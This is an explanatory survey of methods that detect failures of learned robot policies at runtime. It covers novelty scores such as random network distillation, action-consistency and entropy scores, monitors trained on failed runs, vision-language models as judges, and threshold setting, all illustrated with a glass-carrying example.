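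Random network distillation, or RND, measures unfamiliarity by how badly one neural network copies another. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it to reward game-playing programs for reaching new places in Atari games. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers, using familiar observations only. With $g$ for the target and $f_\theta$ for the predictor, the score is the distance between their outputs:

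$$s_{\text{RND}}(o) = \lVert f_\theta(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

Suppose the target outputs (0.8, −0.3) for a clear glass, and the predictor, which has trained on many clear glasses, outputs (0.7, −0.3). The score is 0.1. For a blue tumbler, the target outputs (0.1, 0.6) but the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.2), so the score is 1.0.

The target's output is a set of meaningless numbers, but it depends only on the input, so predicting it avoids errors caused by randomness in what the camera sees next. A network that had to predict the next camera image would make large errors on anything random, such as a television showing static, however often it had seen one.

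A predictor could in theory learn to copy the target on every input, leaving no error to measure. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The error on the other digit fell as its number of training images rose, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy. But poor training can also cause a large error, so a high score does not always indicate novelty.

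FAIL-Detect's main score, logpZO, uses a flow, a network that gradually moves points from one distribution to another. Xu and colleagues train the flow to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise, a round cloud centred on zero. At runtime, the monitor sends each new observation through the flow and squares its distance from the centre. If an observation has 64 numbers, a familiar one should score about 64, give or take 11, and an unfamiliar one should score higher. Computing the probability of the observation itself would be more direct, but it requires a quantity that is hard to estimate when the observation has many numbers.

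Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and found that logpZO performed best. In the five environments that Römer and colleagues used, logpZO and RND had similar balanced accuracy (0.69 and 0.67), but RND caught more failures (89% compared with 55%) and raised false alarms in more of the successful runs (55% compared with 16%).

### What the planned actions reveal

When a policy predicts a chunk of sixteen actions and the robot executes only the first eight before the next prediction, the last eight actions of one chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use this overlap to look for erratic behaviour. If one chunk moves a glass to the left of a vase and the next moves it to the right, the arm may hit the vase.

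Comparing two single chunks would cause needless alarms, because many policies choose partly at random between routes that are equally good. The team's score, STAC, therefore has the policy generate a whole batch of possible chunks each time. It computes a statistical distance $D_i$ between the overlapping parts of batches $i$ and $i+1$, then adds up all the distances since the start of the run:

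$$\eta_j = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_j$$

Slight but persistent jitter adds up in the running total until it triggers an alarm. The total also grows with time, and Römer and colleagues found that running totals detect failures late, and mostly because failed runs last longer.

STAC can also react to a harmless decision. Suppose half the sampled paths pass the vase on the left and half on the right. Once the arm starts moving left, every newly sampled path goes left. The two batches differ a lot, although nothing is wrong.

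Action-chunk entropy, the score that Römer and colleagues developed, looks at one batch at a time and measures how scattered it is. They divide the space of predicted gripper positions into cells and count the share of samples $p_c$ in each cell $c$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

They compute it separately for each future step and add the results over the chunk. A single calculation over whole chunks would need far more samples than a graphics processor can generate while the robot is moving.

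Variance gives the wrong answer when two different actions are both correct, though it would be simpler to compute. Suppose the vase stands directly in the glass's way and the cells are 5 cm wide. The table compares three batches by their sideways position as they pass the vase and lists the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

| Sampled paths | Standard deviation | Entropy |
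|---|---|---|
| All 18 cm to the left | 0 cm | 0 bits |
| Half 18 cm to the left, half 18 cm to the right | 18 cm | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from 20 cm left to 20 cm right | 11.5 cm | 3 bits |

Only the third batch is worrying, because many of its paths run into the vase, but the second has the highest standard deviation. Entropy ranks the three correctly because it depends on how many cells the samples occupy and how evenly they fill them, regardless of how far apart the cells are.

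If the people who demonstrated the task took many different routes, the samples can be scattered, and their entropy high, even in successful runs. The threshold then has to be higher, so the monitor may miss failures.

In three simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues found that entropy caught 76–99% of failures and STAC caught 9–49%. But entropy also raised false alarms in 39–57% of successful runs, compared with 4–14% for STAC. Entropy had higher balanced accuracy on two tasks and tied with STAC at 0.71 on the third, PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Agia and colleagues had reported more than 0.90 for STAC on PushT. Much of the gap is probably because they used the running total, whereas Römer and colleagues summed only the latest 15 chunks.

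### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

The glass example shows the central weakness of these monitors.

| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Clear glass reaches the right shelf | Clear glass ends up neatly on the wrong shelf |
| Unfamiliar scene | Blue tumbler reaches the right shelf | Blue tumbler slips |

A novelty score separates familiar situations from unfamiliar ones (the rows of this table), but a failure monitor has to separate successes from failures (the columns). The novelty score raises false alarms about the blue tumbler and can also miss the clear glass on the wrong shelf. Scores based on actions may miss that failure too, because the arm's plans can be steady while it carries the glass to the wrong place. Researchers often call this failing confidently.

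In tests, policies often fail in normal scenes and succeed in altered ones. Römer and colleagues ran three simulated tasks in both kinds of scene. The policies failed in 11%, 40% and 60% of runs in normal scenes, and still succeeded in 57%, 36% and 29% of runs in altered scenes. In a test by Xu and colleagues, a real robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels could still do so with a green one.

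### FIPER requires two warnings

FIPER raises an alarm only when an observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are scattered, which is meant to avoid alarms about harmless novelty. It measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the policy's embeddings, and scatter by action-chunk entropy. Römer and colleagues also tried RND on raw images, but it worked much worse. They argue that it then reacts to visual noise the policy has learned to ignore.

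A policy can often recover from one strange moment, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent chunks. With windows of $w_O$ and $w_A$ chunks, the two sums at chunk $t$ are

$$\eta_O(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{w_O-1} s_{\text{RND}}(t-k), \qquad \eta_A(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{w_A-1} s_{\text{ACE}}(t-k)$$

where $s_{\text{ACE}}$ is the entropy score. Early in a run, the sums cover the chunks so far. FIPER raises an alarm only when $\eta_O$ and $\eta_A$ both exceed their thresholds, which come from successful runs.

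In the invented example below, each window covers three chunks. The threshold is 1.6 for the novelty sum and 5 for the entropy sum.

| Chunk | Novelty | Novelty sum | Entropy | Entropy sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 | Only if one score is enough |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

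The isolated spike at chunk 3 does not cause an alarm. At chunk 5 the scene has been unfamiliar for long enough to pass the first threshold, but the policy's plans still mostly agree, so FIPER does not raise an alarm until chunk 6.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in three simulated environments and two real ones, and altered the scenes to cause more failures.

| Task | Test runs | What the team altered | Failures caught | False alarms |
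|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes | 400, simulated | Block sizes, box positions | 75% | 43% |
| Placing a block on a target area | 800, simulated | Block sizes, target position | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 300, simulated | Block shape and size | 98% | 56% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 20, real | Rope position and rotation | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair under a table | 20, real | Chair's starting position | 100% | 7% |
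| Average of the five tasks | | | 91% | 35% |

The rope task shows why a check before the start would not be enough. Rotating the rope about its own axis changes how it bends, but the first image doesn't show this difference. It appears only after the robot has laid down one end and the rope springs back.

The 91% average gives each task equal weight, although the block-placing task supplied more than half the failures and the two real tasks together supplied only about 17. When tasks are weighted by their number of runs, FIPER caught about 86% of failures and raised false alarms in about 42% of successes. It caught all of the roughly 17 failures in the real tasks, but its true miss rate there could still be about 16%.

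The team chose the window lengths and threshold type that performed best across the five environments, for both FIPER and its competitors. Failed runs therefore influenced FIPER's settings, although it was not trained on them, and its results on a new task may well be worse. The chosen windows were 25 and 50 chunks long. No chair-pushing run lasted more than 22 chunks, so both sliding windows covered the whole run there and the sums were effectively running totals.

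The second score, RND, also helped less than the average suggests. Entropy alone caught 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 44% of successful runs. Adding RND cut the false alarm rate by nine percentage points, but most of that gain came from the two real tasks, especially chair pushing, where the rate fell from 40% to 7%. In the three larger simulated tests, it fell by only one to three points.

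If a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, the monitor can raise an alarm when either score passes its threshold. The team tried both rules with three types of threshold, two of which appear below. Alarm times are averaged over the failures caught and given as a share of the time limit.

| Rule | Threshold type | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Sensitive | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
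| Either score | Sensitive | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Both scores | Strict | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | Strict | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

With sensitive thresholds, the either-score rule is useless because it sets off an alarm at the start of almost every run. The first and last rows make the best comparison because their catch rates are similar. With a 20-second limit, the either-score rule would raise its alarms at 4 seconds on average instead of 6, but it would also raise 22 more false alarms per 100 successful runs.

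Römer and colleagues suggest the either-score rule for robots whose failures could endanger people or damage expensive items. That makes sense if the response to an alarm is safe and causes little disruption, such as slowing down. If each alarm makes an arm carrying a full glass stop abruptly, the extra false alarms may cause more spills than the earlier warnings prevent.

### RAFAIL ignores parts of the scene

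Another way to reduce false alarms is to look for novelty only in the parts of a scene that matter to the task. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) monitors relationships between pairs of objects, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl. Before deployment, a vision-language model examines successful demonstrations and ranks how important each pair is at each stage of the task. Smaller networks learn to estimate that importance while the robot works. Each pair has its own RND detector, which also accounts for the stage of the task. The monitor ignores any pair whose estimated importance is 0.5 or less.

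In the glass example, the relevant pair would be the gripper and the glass during the carry, and the glass and the shelf at the end. A new picture on the wall would belong to neither pair, so it could not set off an alarm.

The team tested RAFAIL on 178 real runs of three tasks: placing an object in a bowl, setting a fallen cup upright, and pouring a ball from a cup. It caught 58.5% of failures and raised false alarms in 11.6% of successes (five of only 43), for a balanced accuracy of 73.4%. The best competing method, action-chunk entropy, reached 65.2%. Without the importance filter, RAFAIL caught 85.9% of failures, but false alarms rose to 69.8%. The filter clearly suppresses alarms about harmless novelty, but it also suppresses them for more than a quarter of the failures.

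RAFAIL also identifies the pair that triggered the alarm, such as "glass and gripper", so an operator knows where to look. Among the failures it caught, the pair matched a human annotator's choice in 93% of cases for placing, 69% for pouring and 68% for setting the cup upright.

FIPER did badly in these tests. The policy had no single compact embedding, so Schneider and colleagues made one by averaging its many feature vectors or taking their maximum. With averaging, RND alone caught 38% of failures, entropy alone 47%, and FIPER 4%. FIPER wasn't designed for this kind of policy, but the result still shows a serious risk of requiring two warnings, because one unsuitable score can block warnings from the other.

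The main safety concern with RAFAIL is its list of pairs, which comes from successful demonstrations. If nobody stood near the robot in those recordings, the list has no pair for the arm and a person. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that RAFAIL may miss failures that involve objects outside its list, forces that aren't visible on camera, or small position errors.

### Catching steady failures

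Agia and colleagues developed STAC as part of Sentinel, a monitor that is also designed to catch confident failures. They divide failures into two groups: erratic behavior, and consistent actions that don't complete the task, for example because the arm stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. STAC looks for the first group. A vision-language model looks for the second by judging the robot's progress from video, given a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Either can raise the alarm.

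STAC, which checks whether a robot's actions are consistent, and a vision-language model, which checks its progress, each catch failures that the other misses. In simulated tests with mostly steady failures, STAC alone caught only 44%, while the two together caught 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real chair-pushing task with ten failed and ten successful runs, STAC caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm.

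STAC also raises fewer false alarms than embedding-based detectors when conditions are unfamiliar but harmless. In the box-closing task with unfamiliar box sizes, three embedding detectors raised an alarm in every successful run, while STAC did so in about 7% of them.

The progress check is slow. GPT-4o, one of the models the team used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, longer than the whole glass run. Agia and colleagues argue that steady failures are less urgent, which is reasonable when an arm has stalled over an empty table but less so when it is steadily pushing a glass off a shelf.

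VLA-FAIL is faster because it doesn't use a second model. It raises an alarm when either the Mahalanobis score or a simpler version of STAC passes its threshold. The simpler version compares one chunk with the next, without generating a batch, and divides the mismatch by the size of the planned movement, because a 1 cm disagreement matters more when the arm is inserting a peg than when it is crossing a table.

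A single change of plan is normal, so the monitor gives each mismatch little weight. Each new score is 90% of the previous score plus 10% of the current mismatch. Starting from zero, one mismatch of 1 raises the score to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65. The whole monitor added 3 milliseconds to the 136 milliseconds one VLA took to produce a chunk, and 1 millisecond to the 77 another took.

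Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy, and on LIBERO-Plus, a large simulated benchmark. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the monitor catches as the threshold changes; 1 is perfect. On a real task with blocks, where the VLA π0.5 moved jerkily when it was failing, the action score reached 0.95, the Mahalanobis score 0.73 and the combination 0.81. When X-VLA, another VLA, worked with a drawer, the action score reached 0.83, the Mahalanobis score 0.90 and the combination 0.91.

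The combination often does worse than the better of its two parts. But nobody knows in advance which part will be better, and results can change a lot from one policy to another. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC scored a near-perfect 1.00 with X-VLA but only 0.45 with π0.5, while VLA-FAIL scored 0.94 and 0.72.

VLA-FAIL still leaves confident failures largely unsolved. Seligmann and colleagues write that it can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because the features and actions both look normal. They say that robots working around people can't rely on its predictions alone for safety. They suggest adding a vision-language model, as Sentinel does, but this brings back the delay.

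A monitor may be able to avoid that delay by reading progress from the policy itself. *Progress Probes $P^2$* describes small probes that read a VLA's internal activations and need no outside model. With π0.5, in simulation and on real robots, they matched or outperformed both monitors based on vision-language models and methods that need failed runs for training. But the probes depend on what the policy represents internally, so if the policy has misread "top shelf" as "bottom shelf", its activations may show good progress towards the wrong shelf.

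## Monitors trained on failed runs, and vision-language models as judges

A monitor built only from successful runs can measure how unusual a run looks, but unusual runs often succeed, and a run sometimes fails without looking unusual. With recordings of both successes and failures, engineers can train a monitor to tell them apart. Such a monitor can learn signs of failure that don't look unusual, such as an arm that closes its gripper on nothing and continues to the shelf. But it learns from particular failures of a particular policy, so its results on new tasks and new policy versions matter at least as much as its results on familiar ones.

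### SAFE learns from whole-run labels

In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA). They took the feature vectors from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions, and combined them into one vector $e_t$ per chunk. Each run has a single label, $y = 1$ for failure or $y = 0$ for success, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

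The idea came from plots of these features for the VLA π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long household tasks. Features from failing runs fell in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. If failures produce similar features across tasks, a monitor could recognise them on tasks absent from its training data.

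SAFE has two variants. The first uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without memory. It gives each chunk a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum of these numbers since the start of the run:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Here $g$ is the network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. For a run of $T$ chunks, training minimises

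$$L_{\text{MLP}} = y\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t - s_t) + (1-y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

This pushes the score towards its maximum, $t$, in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. Suppose the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for five chunks. The scores after each chunk are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.1. The loss is 11.0 if the run failed and 4.0 if it succeeded.

With a running sum, a successful run that gets 0.1 for every chunk also reaches 2.1 after 21 chunks, so the alarm threshold has to rise with time. The loss also gives most weight to the start of a failed run, when nothing may have gone wrong yet, because the first chunk's number counts in all five sums and the last chunk's in only one.

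The second variant uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier chunks. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and its loss is the usual one for yes-or-no classification:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y\log s_t + (1-y)\log(1-s_t)\right]$$

A score of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss at any chunk of a failed run, but only 0.1 in a successful run. Both networks have one or two layers and train in under a minute. They add less than 1 millisecond per policy query, under 1% of the time π0 or π0-FAST needs.

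Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks left out of its training data. The table gives AUROC on a 100-point scale, where random guessing scores 50. The comparison method, nearest neighbours, trains no network and instead checks whether the current features lie closer to stored features from failed runs or from successful ones.

| Method | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
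|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |

On unseen simulated tasks, SAFE's MLP beat nearest neighbours, the best competing method, by four points. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, one of the four simulated settings, where the MLP scored 84.8 and nearest neighbours scored 71.3, but each test had only one unseen task per robot. Averaged over the other three settings, all on LIBERO-10, the scores were 75.7 and 74.8. Most of SAFE's accuracy there seems to come from the policy's features and the labelled failures, and the trained network seems to add little.

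The real-robot test used 13 tasks on a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Gu and colleagues repeated the test five times, leaving out three tasks each time. Features from failures did not form a separate region in this test, which they attribute to the greater variety of tasks. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed through unstable actions that moved the arm out of the camera's view, which may partly explain why features from failures shared a region there.

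### Hide-and-Seek looks for the informative part of a run

SAFE gives every moment of a failed run the same label. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues) avoids this with two losses that still need only whole-run labels.

The first loss compares a failed run $f$ with a successful run $s$, using only the highest score in each:

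$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\left(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{s}\right)$$

The loss is zero once the failed run's peak score exceeds the successful run's peak score by the margin $m_r$. The timing of the peaks doesn't matter, so the early part of a failed run can keep a low score. The second loss compares scores within the failed run. It treats the largest jump in the score as the onset of failure and requires the average score after the jump to exceed the average before it by a margin $m_o$.

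Suppose a failed run scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. With $m_r = 1$, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training pushes the two peaks further apart. The largest jump in the failed run comes at the third score. The scores before it average 0.15, and the scores from it onward average 0.75. This gap of 0.6 exceeds $m_o = 0.5$, so the second loss is zero.

The second loss is circular, because the presumed onset comes from the monitor's own scores. Used alone, it gives a balanced accuracy of only 0.58 for OpenVLA and 0.60 for π0. Most of the accuracy comes from the first loss, which compares peaks and reaches 0.83 and 0.86 alone. Using both losses raises these figures to 0.84 and 0.89.

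The table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. The last two rows are from a real arm running π0.5.

| Test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, MLP | Best method other than SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Cube tasks | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Hide-and-Seek came first every time, although it was nearly tied with nearest neighbours on VLABench, another simulated benchmark. Park and colleagues also trained their network with every step given the label of the whole run, keeping all other settings the same. Balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points for both policies, which is good evidence that uniform labels hurt this kind of monitor.

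### ActProbe uses only the actions

A monitor that uses internal features needs access to the policy's network, which the owner of a commercial model may not give. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue that these features mix the look of a scene with the robot's behaviour, so a monitor can end up learning the training tasks. Their monitor instead takes two numbers from the action chunks that the policy already outputs.

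The first number, temporal consistency error (TCE), compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks, much as VLA-FAIL does. If a chunk has $H$ actions and the robot executes $s$ of them before the next query, $H - s$ actions overlap. With $D$ numbers per action,

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i|t-s} - a_{t+i|t}\right\rVert^2$$

where $a_{t+i|t}$ is the action planned at time $t$ for time $t+i$. The second number, action chunk magnitude (ACM), is the length of the whole chunk treated as one vector, $\lVert a_t \rVert$. It is large when the policy commands big corrections.

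Suppose the arm moves along one line, and the old chunk plans moves of 1 cm and 1 cm for the moments both chunks cover. The new chunk plans moves of 1, 3, 2 and 2 cm, the first two of which are for those same moments. The TCE is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, and the ACM is $\sqrt{1+9+4+4} \approx 4.2$.

An LSTM combines these numbers over time, with a direct path that lets a sudden jump affect the score at once. A text embedding of the task instruction sets the network's starting state. The monitor also receives the elapsed time as a share of the time limit. This can raise its test scores for the wrong reason, because failed runs tend to last longer. The monitor adds about 3 milliseconds per query.

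Huang and colleagues measured AUROC from the first quarter of each run. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averaged 73.8 and the MLP version of SAFE averaged 64.8. On seen tasks, they averaged 77.3 and 76.2. Action signals seem to carry over to new tasks better than internal features do. But like other action-based scores, both action signals can miss confident failures.

Unlike Park and colleagues, Huang and colleagues gave every step the label of the whole run. They found no consistent gain from using a label that rises during a failed run instead. The two results are compatible because the rising label depends only on time, without any search for the informative moment.

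ActProbe did badly when it was moved from simulation to a real robot. The team took a monitor trained on GR00T's simulated runs, kept its threshold, and applied it to recordings of GR00T controlling a humanoid robot. It was right in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE. A program that always raises an alarm is right in every failed run, and one that never does is right in every successful run, so one of the two must be right in at least 12 of the 24 attempts, which is more than ActProbe's 11.

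### ReAP scores an action before the robot carries it out

The monitors above use what the policy has already computed. ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, adds a forecast of what the proposed actions will do.

They first train a detector that compresses the camera images into a vector $z_t$ and turns it into a risk between 0 and 1. They then freeze the detector and train a predictor, which estimates how the next $H$ actions, $A_t$, will change that vector:

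$$\hat{z}_{t+H} = z_t + \Delta(z_t, A_t)$$

The full predictor also uses more detailed image features. Training compares $\hat{z}_{t+H}$ with the vector from the image the camera recorded $H$ steps later. In use, the detector's final layer turns the predicted vector into a risk. Just before the arm swings a firmly held glass sideways, the detector's risk should be low and the predictor's high. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold.

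Liu and colleagues checked whether the predictor used the actions by replacing them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so it was not relying on the images alone.

Across four simulated settings, ReAP averaged 0.800 in balanced accuracy and 0.708 in time-weighted accuracy. Under the time-weighted measure, a failure caught 40% of the way through a run gets 0.6 of full credit. ReAP's average alarm came 40.5% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. The detector alone scored 0.782 and 0.684, with an average alarm at 48.7%, so adding forecasting improved accuracy slightly and made alarms noticeably earlier.

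On a real robot arm, the team trained and tested the monitor on the same three tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, compared with 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68 for SAFE. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to a policy query of 67 milliseconds.

The same monitor can score very differently in two laboratories, so small leads in such comparisons deserve caution. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.69 for the MLP version of SAFE, while Park and colleagues measured 0.82 on seen tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones.

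### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can judge a run from its recording and the written instruction, without any data from the policy. In principle, the same judge can therefore work with different policies and robots. Engineers use such judges to label recordings, reward a policy during training, rank policies, and decide whether a robot should try again.

Different judges get different images. Guardian, the judge that Pacaud and colleagues trained, gets images from before and after each step of a task and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can catch a missed grasp before the robot starts the next step, but it can't catch a glass slipping while the robot carries it, because it gets no images taken during the step.

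Response time limits how often a vision-language model can check a run. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the frames recorded so far and asked whether the run was failing. Each answer took 2.34 seconds, compared with 0.001 seconds for Hide-and-Seek. In the glass example, queries sent one after another would start at 0, 2.3, 4.7 and 7.0 seconds. The glass starts to slide at 5.0 seconds and hits the person's foot at 6.9 seconds. The first query to include the slide would therefore start just after the impact, and its answer would arrive at 9.4 seconds.

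Repeated queries also create more chances for false alarms. Park and colleagues counted a run as failed if the model answered "failure" at least once, and the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71. If a judge wrongly answers "failure" 2% of the time and its errors are independent, 64% of successful runs with 50 queries will have at least one false alarm. Requiring two "failure" answers in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would delay real alarms further.

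#### How reliable the judges are

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to measure how well these models recognise the outcome of a finished attempt. It contains 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes from fourteen sources, twelve of them real-world. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The team gave thirteen models the task instruction and either the video or 32 evenly spaced frames, and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives each model's average over the thirteen sources that contain both outcomes.

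| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 |
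| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 |
| FailSense-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 |

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong about one time in four. It dates from 2025 and stronger general models have appeared since, so current models may score higher than 0.77.

Results varied widely between sources. Gemini reached 0.90 on the real part of RoboFAC and 0.89 on bin picking, but only 0.60 on precise assembly. The models did well when the outcome was clear from an object's visible movement, but were close to guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made proper contact. Although the models' errors overlapped little, a majority vote of the best three reached only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model in that comparison, at about three times the cost.

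Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected wrong answers by hand, mostly Gemma's, and saw a bias towards answering "success". In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. In another, the bowl lay upside down throughout. Longer reasoning did not seem to help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with about 28% more text than its right ones. They followed no fixed protocol, so their inspection cannot show how common the bias is. A judge with this bias would miss failures, which is the more dangerous error for a safety monitor.

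All five models trained for failure detection scored below the general models they started from, though two of them by less than a percentage point. Guardian beat its starting model on the two sources that Pacaud and colleagues had built themselves, but on the other eleven it scored 0.60 and its starting model 0.64.

Published accuracies can hide this problem. RoboFAC-7B reached 80.6% accuracy in its developers' evaluation, where 79.7% of the runs were failures. A program that always answers "failure" would have scored 79.7%. On FailBench, RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" almost every time.

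A newer judge shows the same pattern, with higher scores. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned a model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. The model judges each attempt from ten frames and, where available, final images from extra cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a robot model included in its training data. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890 and the original model's was 0.900, so fine-tuning brought no measurable gain there.

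Both FailBench and RoboJev test judgements about attempts that are already over, so their scores don't show whether a judge could give a warning in time.

### New tasks, new robots and new policy versions

When the task changes, a monitor can get worse at ranking runs and can exceed its calibrated false-alarm rate. SAFE's AUROC on the real arm fell from 86.8 on seen tasks to 64.2 on unseen ones. In three of its five test settings, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks also exceeded the target Gu and colleagues had set using seen tasks.

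The task description also affects how well a monitor performs. When Huang and colleagues gave ActProbe the instruction from an unrelated kind of task, its AUROC on opening doors and drawers fell from 83 to 49, below the 71 it reached with no instruction.

Navasardyan and colleagues write that monitors using internal features also lose accuracy within a familiar task when there is clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by changing the images or instructions, rerunning the unchanged policy, and using the new runs to train and calibrate the monitor. In the calibration runs for OpenVLA, these changes raised the share of failures from 16% to 80%. The method recovers part of the lost accuracy, but somebody has to think of the right changes in advance.

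A policy update can break a monitor even if the robot behaves exactly as before. Suppose a monitor's score is the policy's first internal feature minus its second. A failing run with features (3, 1) scores 2, and a successful run with features (1, 3) scores −2. If an update swaps the two features and also swaps the weights that turn them into actions, the robot's actions stay the same, but the failing run now scores −2 and the successful one scores 2.

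Ordinary training does nothing to keep the meaning of a policy's internal features fixed when the policy is updated. Gu and colleagues used two versions of a π0 policy, trained separately for two robots, and had to train a SAFE monitor for each because their internal features differed.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measures this loss on recorded real-robot runs of four VLAs. When only runs of the same task were compared, an unchanged monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 on its training task to 0.536, close to guessing, after a switch to other conditions. The paper proposes recalculating only the monitor's last layer after each run, using that run's outcome. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the original one, so a single odd run can't change it too much. After unannounced changes of task or policy version, the updated monitor ranked failures better than the unchanged one for all four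 VLAs.

The remedy requires a correct outcome label for every run. A person can label the runs, but a fleet of robots would probably need an automatic judge, and the judge's mistakes would affect the monitor.

Monitors that use only actions aren't affected by changes in a policy's internal features, but they still depend on how a particular policy moves the robot. When Huang and colleagues applied a monitor trained on GR00T to π0.5 without retraining the monitor, its AUROC ranged from 58 to 70 across six kinds of task. When they used ActProbe with a policy that was still learning, they retrained ActProbe from scratch and reset its threshold at every update, using recent runs plus 200 older ones to provide enough failures.

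A retrained monitor also needs a new test. If the updated policy succeeds in 95% of runs, collecting 30 new failures takes about 600 runs.

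## Setting the alarm threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. The usual way to set the threshold is conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of past successful runs.

### A threshold from 19 successful runs

Suppose the arm carries the glass to the shelf successfully 19 times, in runs not used to train the monitor. The engineers record the highest score in each run and set the threshold at the largest of the 19. Only the highest score matters, because the monitor raises an alarm if the score passes the threshold even once. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used this rule, with 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target.

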